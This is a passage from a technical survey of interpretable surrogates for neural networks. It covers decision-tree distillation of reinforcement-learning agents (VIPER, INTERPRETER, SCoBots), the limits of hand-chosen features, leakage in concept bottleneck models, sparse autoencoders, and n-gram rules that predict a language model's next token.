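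$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

the difference between the teacher's action and the worst one available.

In cart-pole, an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it and earns one point per step. Suppose 150 steps remain. If the pole is nearly upright, the teacher can correct either push, so both actions are worth about 150 and the weight is close to zero. If the pole is about to fall and the wrong push would end the episode three steps later, the weight is 150 − 3 = 147.

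VIPER works as follows:

1. The teacher plays several episodes (ten in the Pong experiment), and the program records each state with the teacher's action.
2. The program draws a new training set from these records, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. CART fits a tree to the new set.
4. The tree plays the next episodes, the teacher supplies the correct actions, and the program adds them to the records.
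5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 (for 80 rounds in Pong) and returns the best tree.

When a teacher outputs only a probability for each action, VIPER uses the logarithm of that probability in place of $Q$. The weight then reflects how low a probability the teacher assigns to an action rather than how much reward the action would lose. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical guarantees for DAgger don't apply to CART trees.

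The main test was Pong, an Atari game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The score runs from −21 to 21, and the teacher won every point. The table gives the smallest tree that reached each score.

| Score in Pong | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The last point alone made VIPER's tree six times larger. On cart-pole, a three-node tree with a single test earned the full reward. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and earned 4,014, compared with the teacher's 4,189. The robot needs continuous forces, which the tree can only approximate in steps because each leaf has a fixed output.

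These sizes are now mainly of historical interest, because later work obtained smaller trees and did not confirm VIPER's advantage over DAgger. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) found that on standard Pong, trees of a given size scored about the same with and without the weights. They suggest three possible reasons: their teacher may have estimated $Q$ poorly, their trees used oblique tests, and they limited the number of leaves, whereas Bastani and colleagues limited depth.

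Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, reused VIPER's Pong teacher and limited every tree to a size of 80, without specifying whether this counts nodes or leaves. Their best trees still scored 21, so VIPER's 769-node tree is far larger than that score requires.

### What the Pong tree left out

VIPER's teacher for Pong took images of the screen as input, while the tree took a few numbers extracted from those images. The paper describes these inputs as seven-dimensional but lists eight: the ball's horizontal and vertical position and velocity, and the paddle's position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The tree therefore replaces only the part of the teacher that selects moves, not the part that locates the ball.

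In a footnote, Bastani and colleagues say that "this limitation is reasonable for safety-critical systems" and that most verification tasks need a model of the environment in such terms anyway. That is a fair defence of their project, which aimed to prove properties of the trees and then use them as controllers, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the original network does with an image.

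VIPER's tree did not take the height of the opponent's paddle as an input, so it could not have revealed whether its teacher relied on it. Networks can learn to do so, because the paddle's height has a 99.9% correlation with the ball's and an agent can therefore play well by following the opponent. Kohler and colleagues extracted a Pong program with six conditional statements, one of which tests the opponent's height. When they replaced that height with the ball's, the program scored about the same in the normal game and no longer did worse against an opponent that stands still after returning the ball.

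### Equal reward, different behaviour

Bastani and colleagues report that their trees match their teachers' reward. Fidelity is a stricter requirement, since two agents can earn the same reward even if they act differently. An agent with perfect fidelity must earn its teacher's reward, but an example in the VIPER paper shows that high, imperfect fidelity guarantees little about reward.

With numbers filled in, the example is a corridor of 21 squares with the agent starting in the middle. The teacher walks nine squares to the left and steps down through a door to a reward of 33. A copy that always goes left agrees with the teacher on 10 of the 11 squares it visits, but walks past the door and earns nothing. Another copy, which always goes right, agrees with the teacher only on the last square, where there is no choice, and earns more than 32. VIPER's weights favour the second copy, which makes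 sense for a controller, but that copy is almost useless for explaining the teacher.

For a simplified Pong with five state variables and a wall in place of the opponent, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in tests. Bastani and colleagues then used a solver to search for a starting position from which the tree could lose, and found one. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The teacher did not have this fault. After they added one more test at the top of the tree, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The repaired tree is a better controller, but the proof does not apply to the teacher.

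Li and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how much the states a tree visits differ from those its teacher visits. On Pong, VIPER's trees and those from Li and colleagues' own method both matched the teacher's reward, but the discrepancy was 0.3445 for VIPER and 0.0871 for their method. Their method takes all its training data from the teacher's play and chooses the tree's tests according to how much reward each action would lose, so it can distinguish a slightly worse action from a disastrous one. VIPER's weights depend only on the state, so all wrong actions in a given state count equally.

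A version of VIPER that used only the teacher's play had about the same discrepancy as Li and colleagues' method but scored −7.6. A small discrepancy in the states visited therefore does not guarantee good play. In Pong, a paddle that just misses the ball loses the point, even if most of the rally looked the same.

These results suggest that controllers and explanations need different training data. A tree that will act as a controller needs examples from the states its own mistakes lead to. In a tree meant to explain the teacher, those examples use up tests on situations the teacher never reaches. Most of this research has aimed to build controllers. For example, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extended VIPER to groups of agents in *MAVIPER*, with trees of depth six at most. They judged the trees by task performance because they wanted to deploy them instead of the teachers.

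### Oblique trees on lists of objects

INTERPRETER, a 2024 program by Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, produces much smaller trees for Atari games. Its tests can compare either a single variable or the difference between two variables with a threshold. In Pong, it is useful to test whether the paddle is above or below the ball. INTERPRETER can do this with one test on the difference between their heights, but an axis-aligned tree has to approximate it with the staircase described earlier.

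The inputs are the positions of the objects on the screen. INTERPRETER first removes those that never change, such as those of ladders. In Seaquest, a submarine game, this reduces the number of variables from 172 to 54 and the number of possible pairwise differences from 14,706 to 1,431. Without this step, INTERPRETER ran out of memory on the games with the most variables. It then collects data in ten rounds of 10,000 steps with DAgger or VIPER's weighted version, fits the trees with CART and converts the best one into a Python program.

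Oblique trees with up to 64 nodes matched or beat their teachers in six of eight Atari games. No axis-aligned tree came close to the teachers, even with many more tests. Tennis was also too hard for the oblique trees, although two 32-node trees, one for each side of the net, did better together than a single 64-node tree. On simulated robots, the method matched the teachers for a half-cheetah and a swimmer but failed on two robots that have to stay upright.

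These programs are short enough to edit. The Seaquest agent earned points for shooting enemies but rarely brought rescued divers to the surface, the game's stated aim. Kohler and colleagues added one rule at the top of a 32-node program to make the agent go up whenever a diver is present. The share of games in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

The evidence that people can understand these policies is weaker. Kohler and colleagues argue that differences between variables are still easy to understand because they are distances along one axis. This is true of the paddle and the ball, but one test in the Seaquest program subtracts a submarine's earlier horizontal position from a shark's vertical position, so the result isn't a distance along either axis. In a survey of 19 machine-learning practitioners, INTERPRETER received higher interpretability ratings than three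 other methods. The survey covered only Pong, and participants gave opinions rather than predictions and were told that they didn't have to read the policies carefully.

### A larger comparison

In 2025, Kohler and colleagues distilled about 40,000 policies and measured their running time and program size as described earlier. Only about 400 were for Atari games. These included linear policies, small neural networks, and axis-aligned and oblique trees with at most 128 nodes. Some solved Pong, which has 20 state variables, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180. The small neural networks also failed on Seaquest, so the failure is not specific to trees.

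The two studies define success differently, so this result can be consistent with INTERPRETER's success in most Atari games. In the INTERPRETER study, a tree succeeds if it scores as high as its own teacher, however good or bad that teacher is. The 2025 study sets a fixed threshold for each game, based on the lower of a trained agent's score and a human's. The threshold is 14 points in Pong and 2,000 in Seaquest. A tree that matches a teacher scoring 1,500 in Seaquest would therefore succeed in the first study and fail in the second. INTERPRETER's Pong program scored 15.5, so it would succeed by both definitions.

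The teachers were also trained with different algorithms, and the 2025 study does not describe removing variables that never change. INTERPRETER's tests showed that removing them greatly improves performance. Seaquest may therefore be solvable with a small tree, but neither study demonstrates this.

Kohler and colleagues also trained a random forest to predict the two measures of readability, running time and size in bytes, from each task's properties. The number of state variables was the strongest predictor of both, with an importance of 80.9% for running time and 35.5% for size. The next strongest predictor of size was the gap between the teacher's reward and the threshold, at 17.4%.

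This agrees with the theory that more inputs make a readable copy harder, but it is not strong evidence for it. Thirteen of the 16 tasks have 24 variables or fewer, and the other three are all Atari games with at least 180, so the forest could hardly separate the effect of many variables from that of a difficult game. Part of the effect on running time also arises because a linear policy multiplies every variable by a weight, which takes longer with 180 variables than with 20, even if most of the weights hardly matter.

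### Trees on raw pixels

Both Atari studies take their lists of objects from OCAtari, which reads them from the game's memory. Kohler and colleagues explain that this reduces computation and that detecting objects was not the focus of their work. INTERPRETER's method would be impractical with pixels. Atari agents commonly receive four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 inputs, which have about 398 million pairwise differences. INTERPRETER had already run out of memory with fewer than 200 inputs. The difference in brightness between two pixels is also a poor measure of the distance between a paddle and a ball.

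At least two groups have fitted trees to an agent's raw pixels. Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a racing game with 12 possible actions and greyscale images of 96 by 96 pixels. Axis-aligned trees of depth 16 or more drove as well as the teacher on a single track. A tree for three tracks needed a depth of 20 and had a fidelity above 99% on held-out frames. Soft trees like those of Frosst and Hinton could not complete the task.

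This is the best result for a pixel tree here, but the task was unusually narrow. The car started each lap from a standstill at the same place, and the researchers tested the trees on the tracks that had supplied the training data. They had only 4,068 frames from all three tracks and used 90% of them for training. They chose the held-out frames at random from the same laps, so many probably had near-identical neighbours in the training set. A tree could do well by matching each frame to a place on the track and repeating what the teacher did there. This would also explain why ordinary copying was enough without DAgger.

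The small dataset also limits the size of the tree, which can't have more leaves than there are training frames. The tree for three tracks therefore had at most 3,661 leaves and 7,321 nodes. Even if it was much smaller, each of its tests used a single pixel. The tree had to be deeper for three tracks, which suggests that it would keep growing as the tracks became more varied.

In *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018) used trees to copy a network that plays Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between pipes. The network receives four consecutive images, each reduced to 80 by 80 black or white pixels. The trees test pixels directly, and each leaf holds a linear formula that predicts how much reward an action will bring. Trees with these formulas need fewer leaves than trees with fixed outputs, but a formula with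 a weight for each of 6,400 pixels is too long for a person to read. Liu and colleagues instead highlight the regions of the image that most influence the tree.

The number of pixels also made fitting difficult. Only 20,000 recorded steps fit in 32 gigabytes of memory, and two of the competing methods never finished on Flappy Bird. Ordinary CART trees had many more leaves than the trees with linear formulas but predicted the teacher's values no better. Across their three tasks, Liu and colleagues found that closely matching the teacher's predictions did not ensure a close match in play.

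More recent work has moved away from testing pixels. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) first reduces the four Atari frames to 16 numbers, as Qian and colleagues do. Their trees for LunarLander, where the inputs are physical quantities, test position, speed and angle, while their trees for the Atari games test numbers labelled $F_1$ to $F_{16}$. Qian and colleagues also cut the printed trees to a depth of three to make them legible, but they report fidelity and reward for the full trees. The printed trees have at most eight leaves, and the reported figures don't measure how faithful they are.

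## Features chosen by people and features learned by networks

Most small surrogates of image classifiers and game-playing agents consist of two parts, like the Atari trees of Qian and colleagues, which test numbers that a neural network computes. Write $g$ for the feature extractor, the program or network that turns a raw input $x$ into features, and $T$ for the tree that tests those features. The surrogate approximates the teacher $f$ by

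$$f(x) \approx T(g(x)),$$

so what a person has to read is $T$ plus $g$. Reports of a surrogate's size usually count only $T$. The 39 nodes of the VGG16 tree, for example, leave out the convolutional layers that it needs.

A good choice of $g$ can make the total smaller. The smallest exact tree for the parity of 20 bits has more than a million leaves. If $g$ outputs the feature "the number of ones is odd", $T$ needs only one test and two leaves. A short loop in $g$ can do the counting, so the tree and extractor together fit on a few lines. At the other extreme, $g$ can be the teacher itself. If the only feature is "the teacher outputs yes", a tree with two leaves has perfect fidelity but doesn't explain how the teacher reaches its output.

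Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the length of a function's shortest program, makes the trade exact. Joining the programs for $T$ and $g$ gives a program for the whole surrogate, so apart from a small overhead for the joining,

$$K(T) + K(g) \ge \kappa_f(\delta).$$

As before, $\kappa_f(\delta)$ is the smallest size that keeps the error to at most $\delta$. If $T$ is smaller than this, $g$ must make up the difference. A reader can skip $g$ only if they already understand its outputs and have reason to trust it. For example, a doctor can use the test "heart rate above 120" without studying the monitor's circuits.

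### Fifty features for a team of drones

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) measures how much designed features add. The simulated drones move on a 20-by-20 grid and have 200 steps to capture three fixed targets. At each step, a drone stays put or moves one cell, and sends one of 128 message codes to the drones within eight cells. The codes have no assigned meanings, and the networks learn to use them during training. For each drone, Farooq and Iqbal fitted a CART tree to 100,000 recorded decisions and measured fidelity on 20,000 others.

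A drone observes 14 numbers, which cover its position and velocity, whether a target is in view and how many other drones are nearby. Farooq and Iqbal designed 50 features: 15 spatial ones, such as the distance to the nearest target, 20 about the messages received, and 15 about the task, such as the time remaining. The table gives their results for teams of five.

| Inputs to the tree | Depth | Tests | Fidelity |
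|---|---|---|---|
| 14 raw observations | 15 | not reported | 78.2% |
| With spatial features | 15 | not reported | 89.4% |
| With spatial and message features | 15 | not reported | 94.7% |
| All 50 features | 10 | not reported | 91.2% |
| All 50 features | 12 | not reported | 95.4% |
| All 50 features | 15 | about 1,800 | 97.9% |
| All 50 features | 20 | about 4,200 | 98.3% |

At the same depth, the features raised fidelity by 19.7 points, but the tree is still far too long to read. Counting leaves, the tree of depth 15 has about 3,600 nodes, which fill 72 pages, and each drone has its own tree. Increasing the depth to 20 adds 0.4 points of fidelity and almost 100 pages. Farooq and Iqbal pass the full trees to a program that checks safety properties, and they suggest that human auditors read only subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone leaves.

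Part of the gain comes from extra information. The network receives its neighbours' messages, which are missing from the 14 raw numbers, so a tree restricted to those numbers lacks information the network uses, however large the tree grows. The spatial features include distances to other drones, which a count of neighbours doesn't determine. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from describing the same data in a more convenient way.

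One group of features comes from the teacher network, which gives some neighbours' messages more weight than others. Farooq and Iqbal reproduced these weights with a lookup table, which they filled in by querying the trained network. The table covers 20 distances and 128 codes, so it has 2,560 entries, more than the tree has tests. Fewer than 3% of the tests use the table, but reading the whole surrogate would still require reading it.

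The tree and the network disagreed mostly in crowded places, with 68% of disagreements occurring when at least three other drones were in range and only 7% close to a possible collision. This may explain why the model built from the trees predicted collisions well (0.3% of episodes, against 0.2% for the networks) but success less well (43.8%, against 48.2%). Fidelity alone does not guarantee that either prediction is accurate. For 2.1% disagreement over 200 steps, the worst-case bound on the increase in collision probability is $200 \times 0.021 = 4.2$, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

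### Object lists for Atari games

For Atari games, the usual designed features are lists of the objects on the screen. In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) provide such lists, with each object's category, position, size and colour. One of their methods finds objects in the image by colour and location. The other reads the console's 128 bytes of memory and is about 50 times faster. To learn what each byte does, they tracked objects with the image method while agents played, looked for correlations between the bytes and the objects, and changed single bytes to see what moved on the screen.

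*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduces agents called SCoBots, which are built on these lists. Fixed formulas compute relations between objects, such as distances and speeds. A small neural network learns to play from these relations, and VIPER distills that network into a tree. In Skiing, for example, the tree steers right when the left flag is more than 15 pixels from the skier horizontally. Because the tree imitates the small network, it doesn't explain a network that learned from pixels.

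The formulas supply relations between objects, which a network can compute for itself but an axis-aligned tree can only approximate. When the researchers removed these relations and left only the objects' own properties, the small networks became clearly worse in one of nine games and the trees in six.

### How chosen features mislead

When people choose the list of features, they may omit one that the teacher uses. The tree-fitting algorithm then picks a listed feature that varies with the missing one. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and the SCoBots tree had both on its list. The tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. If the list had left out the opponent, as VIPER's did, the tree could have used the ball's height instead, which would have hidden the teacher's reliance on the opponent's paddle.

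Delfosse and colleagues confirmed the dependence in the SCoBots study by making the opponent invisible. The SCoBots and the networks trained on pixels both fell to the level of random play, although heatmaps of the pixel networks had highlighted the ball as well as the paddles. The researchers then removed the opponent from the list and trained a new agent, which played well whether or not the opponent was visible. Removing the opponent in this way repairs an agent, but removing it from a surrogate's features would hide the fault from an auditor.

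The drone trees may have a similar gap. In the model built from them, drones took on different roles 68.8% of the time, short of the 75% goal. Farooq and Iqbal suggest adding a feature for the target assigned to each drone. They don't report the same figure for the networks, so it is unclear whether the networks fail to divide up the work or the trees fail to describe how they do it.

People also choose features according to what they expect to matter. OCAtari treats small things the agent can interact with as objects and mazes and walls as background, so a tree that tests only OCAtari's object list can't refer to a wall in Ms. Pac-Man. The choice of coordinates also reflects what people expect to matter. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the position of a reference object, usually the player, from every other position, so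 a cauldron five pixels to the player's right has the same coordinates anywhere on the screen.

Derstroff and colleagues tested the choice of reference object in a game where an agent has to catch a moving target among distractors. The agent made 22.4 catches in 500 steps with the player as the reference and 20.7 with the target. It made only 1.8 with ordinary coordinates, 1.4 with a fixed landmark and 0.7 with a distractor. They had to choose the reference by hand, however. A surrogate given only player-centred features will describe its teacher in player-centred terms, whether or not the teacher works that way.

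Finally, the extractor can make mistakes. On seven games, OCAtari's memory reader scored 94% on a measure that combines missed objects and false alarms, with the image method as the standard. Two neural networks that find objects without labelled examples scored 77% and 31%. A teacher that plays from the screen cannot read the game's memory, so a surrogate that takes the same input needs an image-based detector. If a detector misses each object 5% of the time, independently, and a decision depends on three objects, it finds all three only $0.95^3 \approx 86\%$ of the time.

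SCoBots' small networks tolerated object-detection errors fairly well. With 5% of objects missing and typical position errors of three pixels, they learned comparable policies in every game tested except Kangaroo. The test didn't include the distilled trees. When the detector is itself a neural network, part of the surrogate remains unreadable.

### Altered games

To test whether an agent has learned a shortcut, researchers can change the game so that the shortcut stops working. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) introduced HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 such changes. Most make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. For example, the cars in Freeway stop moving, the monkeys and coconuts in Kangaroo disappear, and the opponent in Pong stands still after returning the ball.

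More than 120 people each practised one of 15 games and then played an altered version. Their scores rose in 13 games and fell in two. The agents mostly did worse on the altered versions. IMPALA, the strongest pixel-based agent, lost more than half its score in 10 games. SCoBots had the smallest loss, about 20% overall, and lost less than 30% in nine games. Colour changes hardly affected agents that use object lists, but most gameplay changes caused large losses for all of them.

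A lower score doesn't prove that an agent used a shortcut, since it may simply never have seen a road full of parked cars. The cause is clearer in Pong. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, trained neural networks on different versions of the same input, with these scores:

| What the network receives | Normal game | Opponent stops after its return | Opponent invisible |
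|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale frames | 21 | −4.4 | not reported |
| Frames with the background masked out | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| List of objects and their properties | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

The object list produced the worst result. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are both single numbers on the list, so they are equally easy to use. Blüml and colleagues suggest that a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring pixels, tends to use the ball because the ball touches the agent's own paddle. Masked frames did not have a consistent advantage across other games.

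Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* that listing objects doesn't separate causes from things that vary together. Their program, COMET, searches the game's memory for the formulas that govern each object's movement. In Pong, the same correlation led it to set the opponent's paddle speed equal to the ball's, because that formula was simpler than the true rule. Changing the ball's speed and watching the paddle would expose the error, and the researchers plan to add such experiments to the program.

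Better-chosen coordinates can remove much of the loss. On a set of HackAtari games, Derstroff and colleagues found that two kinds of network lost 30% and 62% of their scores with ordinary coordinates, but only 4% and 7% with player-centred ones. Their pixel-based network also lost 7%, far less than the pixel agents in the 2025 study, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable. The team assumed perfect object detection and fitted no trees. *JAXtari* (2026) should make such experiments easier, because it reimplements Atari-style games so that researchers can edit them directly instead of overwriting memory.

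### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model is a network trained to compute named features before its answer. To train a model that identifies birds, for example, people label each photograph with the species and with concepts such as "black wings". The first part of the model gives each concept a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and the second part predicts the species from the scores. The two parts correspond to $g$ and $T$, although the second is often a neural network too. A user can correct a wrong score, and the model then recalculates its answer.

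Engineers can train the parts separately or together. Joint training minimizes

$$\lambda \times \text{concept error} + \text{label error}.$$

When $\lambda$ is small, accurate concepts lower the training loss much less than accurate labels do, so training can push extra information about the label into the concept scores, a problem called information leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates it with two concepts and a label that is "yes" when at least one is present. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the scores for the first concept followed the label more closely than they followed the concept itself.

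A tree can exploit such scores. Suppose the four combinations are equally common and the model gives these scores:

| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Correct label | Score for concept 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | no | 0.1 |
| absent | present | yes | 0.4 |
| present | absent | yes | 0.9 |
| present | present | yes | 0.9 |

The score for concept 1, rounded to 0 or 1, always shows correctly whether the concept is present. But a tree that only tests whether this score is above 0.2 also gets every label right, so a reader would conclude that concept 2 doesn't matter. The leak also means that correcting a score can make the output wrong. If a user sees that concept 1 is absent in the second case and lowers its score to 0, the output changes from the correct "yes" to "no".

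Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Write $C_i$ for the true value of concept $i$, $\hat{C}_i$ for its score and $Y$ for the label. A model leaks if

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y) \quad \text{or} \quad I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j),$$

which means that a score reveals more than it should about the label or about another concept. In the example, the true value of concept 1 gives 0.31 bits about the label, and its score gives 0.81 bits, which is everything there is to know. The true value gives no information about concept 2, but the score gives half a bit.

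Other measures can miss this leak. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the accuracy a model gains over the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. In the example, the two true concepts together determine the label, so the best predictor is already perfect and the measure is zero. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares how well learned scores and true values predict the label from a growing subset of concepts, starting with the least informative. This would detect the leak, because the learned score for concept 1 alone predicts the label better than its true value does.

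A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the mutual-information approach to four designs, with one training run each. Leakage about the label was 0.05 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.10 for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector and so has more room for extra information. It was 0.11 for ProbCBM and 0.002 for ECBM. ECBM scored lowest because it predicts the label from the image, so its concepts don't have to carry any information about the label.

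The most thorough remedy is to train the two parts separately and round every score to 0 or 1. In the example, a tree that tests only the rounded concept 1 is right in 75% of cases. The reader can see from the shortfall that something is missing, and adding a test for concept 2 restores the tree's accuracy to 100%. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* restricts which concepts can influence each other and the label, and reports that this reduces leakage.

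Rounding lowers accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsies. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the biopsy concepts don't describe, so the model may encode hints about the spread in the score for another concept. Rounding would remove those hints and make the model's recommendations less accurate.

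*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is desirable because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. In an experiment with bird photographs, the performance of models that limit leakage dropped more when they had fewer concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes allowing leakage but training the model to give the right label when users supply all the true concept values.

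That is reasonable for a model built for prediction, but a surrogate has a different purpose. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that an incomplete list can't fully explain a model's predictions even without leakage, but a surrogate without leakage will then have low fidelity, so the reader can tell that the explanation is incomplete. With leakage, fidelity stays high while the influence of one concept is hidden under the name of another.

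### Features from sparse autoencoders

Concept labels cover only what someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder finds features without them, using a network's activations, the numbers that its units output for a given input. It is a small network that encodes a vector of activations $h$ as a longer vector $z$ and then tries to reconstruct $h$:

$$z = \max(0,\; W_1 h + b_1), \qquad \hat{h} = W_2 z + b_2.$$

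Training adjusts the weights to minimize

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction. The second penalizes large entries in $z$ and pushes most entries to zero for any one input. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and a tree can test whether it is active.

A network can represent more features than it has units because few features are active at once. Suppose two units represent three features as the directions $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$, which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, the activations are $(1, 0)$. Their dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative numbers to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, so the encoder correctly identifies the feature. If the first two features are present together, the same calculation gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the encoder identifies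 the right features but at half strength.

Sparse autoencoders could help sparse trees like those of Hada and colleagues, which lost accuracy when a rotation mixed the network's features. In principle, a sparse autoencoder can recover useful directions however the network mixes them, so a tree could test one feature instead of a weighted sum over many units.

However, the extractor becomes larger because it now includes the autoencoder and every layer of the teacher up to the chosen activations. For 4,096 activations and 65,536 features, the autoencoder's two matrices alone contain about 537 million weights. The tree also cannot use anything that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

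The features come without names, so someone has to examine the inputs that activate each one most strongly and describe what those inputs have in common. These descriptions can be wrong in the same way as the names for units in vision models. Something like leakage can also occur. In the example with three directions, the test "feature 1 above 0.7" is true when feature 1 is present alone but false when feature 2 is also present, which a reader who knows only the name of feature 1 would miss. Replacement models for language models use similar learned features, so the same cautions apply to them.

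### The case for a shared vocabulary

Counting the whole extractor against a surrogate may seem unfair, since every explanation uses words that it doesn't define. A pathologist who justifies a treatment by the grade of a tumour doesn't also explain how the eye recognizes a cell. Explanations can be short only if they rely on some shared vocabulary. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that people can also use such a vocabulary to give a model information: a radiologist can tell a concept model that an X-ray shows bone spurs, but can't easily express this by changing pixels.

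Some evidence suggests that named features help people predict what an agent will do. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) distilled agents into decision trees and had a language model put the path for a single decision into plain English. The agents included simulated rescuers who search rooms and clear rubble. Participants predicted the agents' next actions more accurately with these explanations. In 20 situations where a move fitted more than one strategy, explanations based on tree paths correctly identified an agent's searching strategy 18 times, while those based on examples of the agent's past behaviour never did. The simulation already supplied features such as "this room is unexplored", so the vocabulary was exact and no extractor could introduce errors.

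The defence of other surrogates depends on whether the words naming their features mean what they seem to mean. The extractor has to be right even when things that usually occur together stop doing so, as when Pong's opponent stops following the ball. The teacher also has to use the feature, which researchers can test by changing it inside the teacher, as Hada and colleagues did with VGG16. The tree has to remain faithful when it receives yes-or-no values for its concepts instead of scores that can carry hidden information.

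The features in TREPAN's tree for heart disease raise little concern, because the network it copies takes the same 13 measurements directly, without a feature extractor. The distance from a drone to its nearest target is nearly as safe a feature, since anyone can check the formula. An OCAtari object list is suitable when the teacher network receives that list as input. When the teacher plays from pixels, the list may include objects the network never represents, and a tree built on it shows only that the listed features are enough to predict the network's moves in the games the researchers recorded.

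## Rules that predict what a language model will say

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given any such sequence, called the context, it outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the context and runs the model again. A surrogate of the whole model therefore has to predict the next token in any context. Its fidelity is the share of contexts in which its most probable token is the same as the model's.

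A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion contexts of two tokens and 125 trillion of three, too many for a separate rule each. A surrogate has to group contexts, and tests on single words group them badly. "The film was good, not bad" and "The film was bad, not good" contain the same words, so tests for the presence of a word give the same results for both. Tests for a word at a fixed position can distinguish the two sentences, but they have the same problem as pixel tests on a digit that moves. A tree needs three separate tests to find "not" in "not good", "not very good" and "not at all good", because the word is second, third and fourth from the end.

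References to earlier words are even harder to capture with rules. After "Lily gave Ben her hat. Ben thanked", the likely next token is "Lily". A rule list can't express "repeat the giver's name", so it needs a separate rule for each name in each position where it can occur. With 1,000 names and 100 positions, this pattern alone requires 100,000 rules.

### Counts from the training text

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) measured how well rules based on the last few tokens can match a transformer's predictions. The transformer had 160 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories containing 480 million tokens. The rules predict from counts in the same stories.

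Each rule comes from a template with one instruction for each of the last $M$ tokens: keep it, drop it or generalize it. In the context "the tired dog", a template that keeps all three tokens searches the stories for "the tired dog" and counts what comes next. If the template drops "tired", the search is for "the dog". If it generalizes "tired", any token may stand in that place, so the search also finds "the brown dog" and "the happy dog". The rule then gives each token $t$ the probability

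$$R(t) = \frac{\text{number of times } t \text{ follows the pattern}}{\text{number of times the pattern occurs}}.$$

If the pattern occurs 500 times and "slept" follows it 40 times, "slept" gets 8%.

To compare a rule's probabilities $q$ with the model's probabilities $p$, Nguyen used the distance

$$d(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t |p_t - q_t|,$$

which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. For each prediction, a program tried all the templates, kept the one with the smallest distance and checked whether its top token was also the model's. In one story, the model expected "play" after "Roxy loved to". The closest rule kept "loved to" and the full stop before the name, generalized the name and also predicted "play". The story continued with "climb", so the rule reproduced the model's mistake.

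The table gives the agreement on about 22,000 tokens from 100 stories that the model had not seen in training.

| Rules available | $M=1$ | $M=3$ | $M=5$ | $M=7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, drop or generalize each token | 30.0% | 54.3% | 68.8% | 78.0% |
| Keep or drop each token | 30.0% | 53.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| Keep only an unbroken run of the latest tokens | 30.0% | 52.2% | 61.5% | 65.6% |
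| One fixed rule (back-off) | 30.0% | 48.7% | 54.6% | 56.7% |

Choosing the closest rule by the largest difference in any single token's probability, instead of by $d$, raised the best figure to 79%. With that measure, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia agreed with the closest rule on 68% of tokens.

Nguyen reports 233 distinct templates for $M=6$ and 378 for $M=7$. The second figure seems to be a mistake, because the definition gives 610, made up of 377 templates that reach back exactly seven tokens and the 233 shorter ones. Either number looks small enough to read, but two facts make the result much weaker evidence for a readable surrogate.

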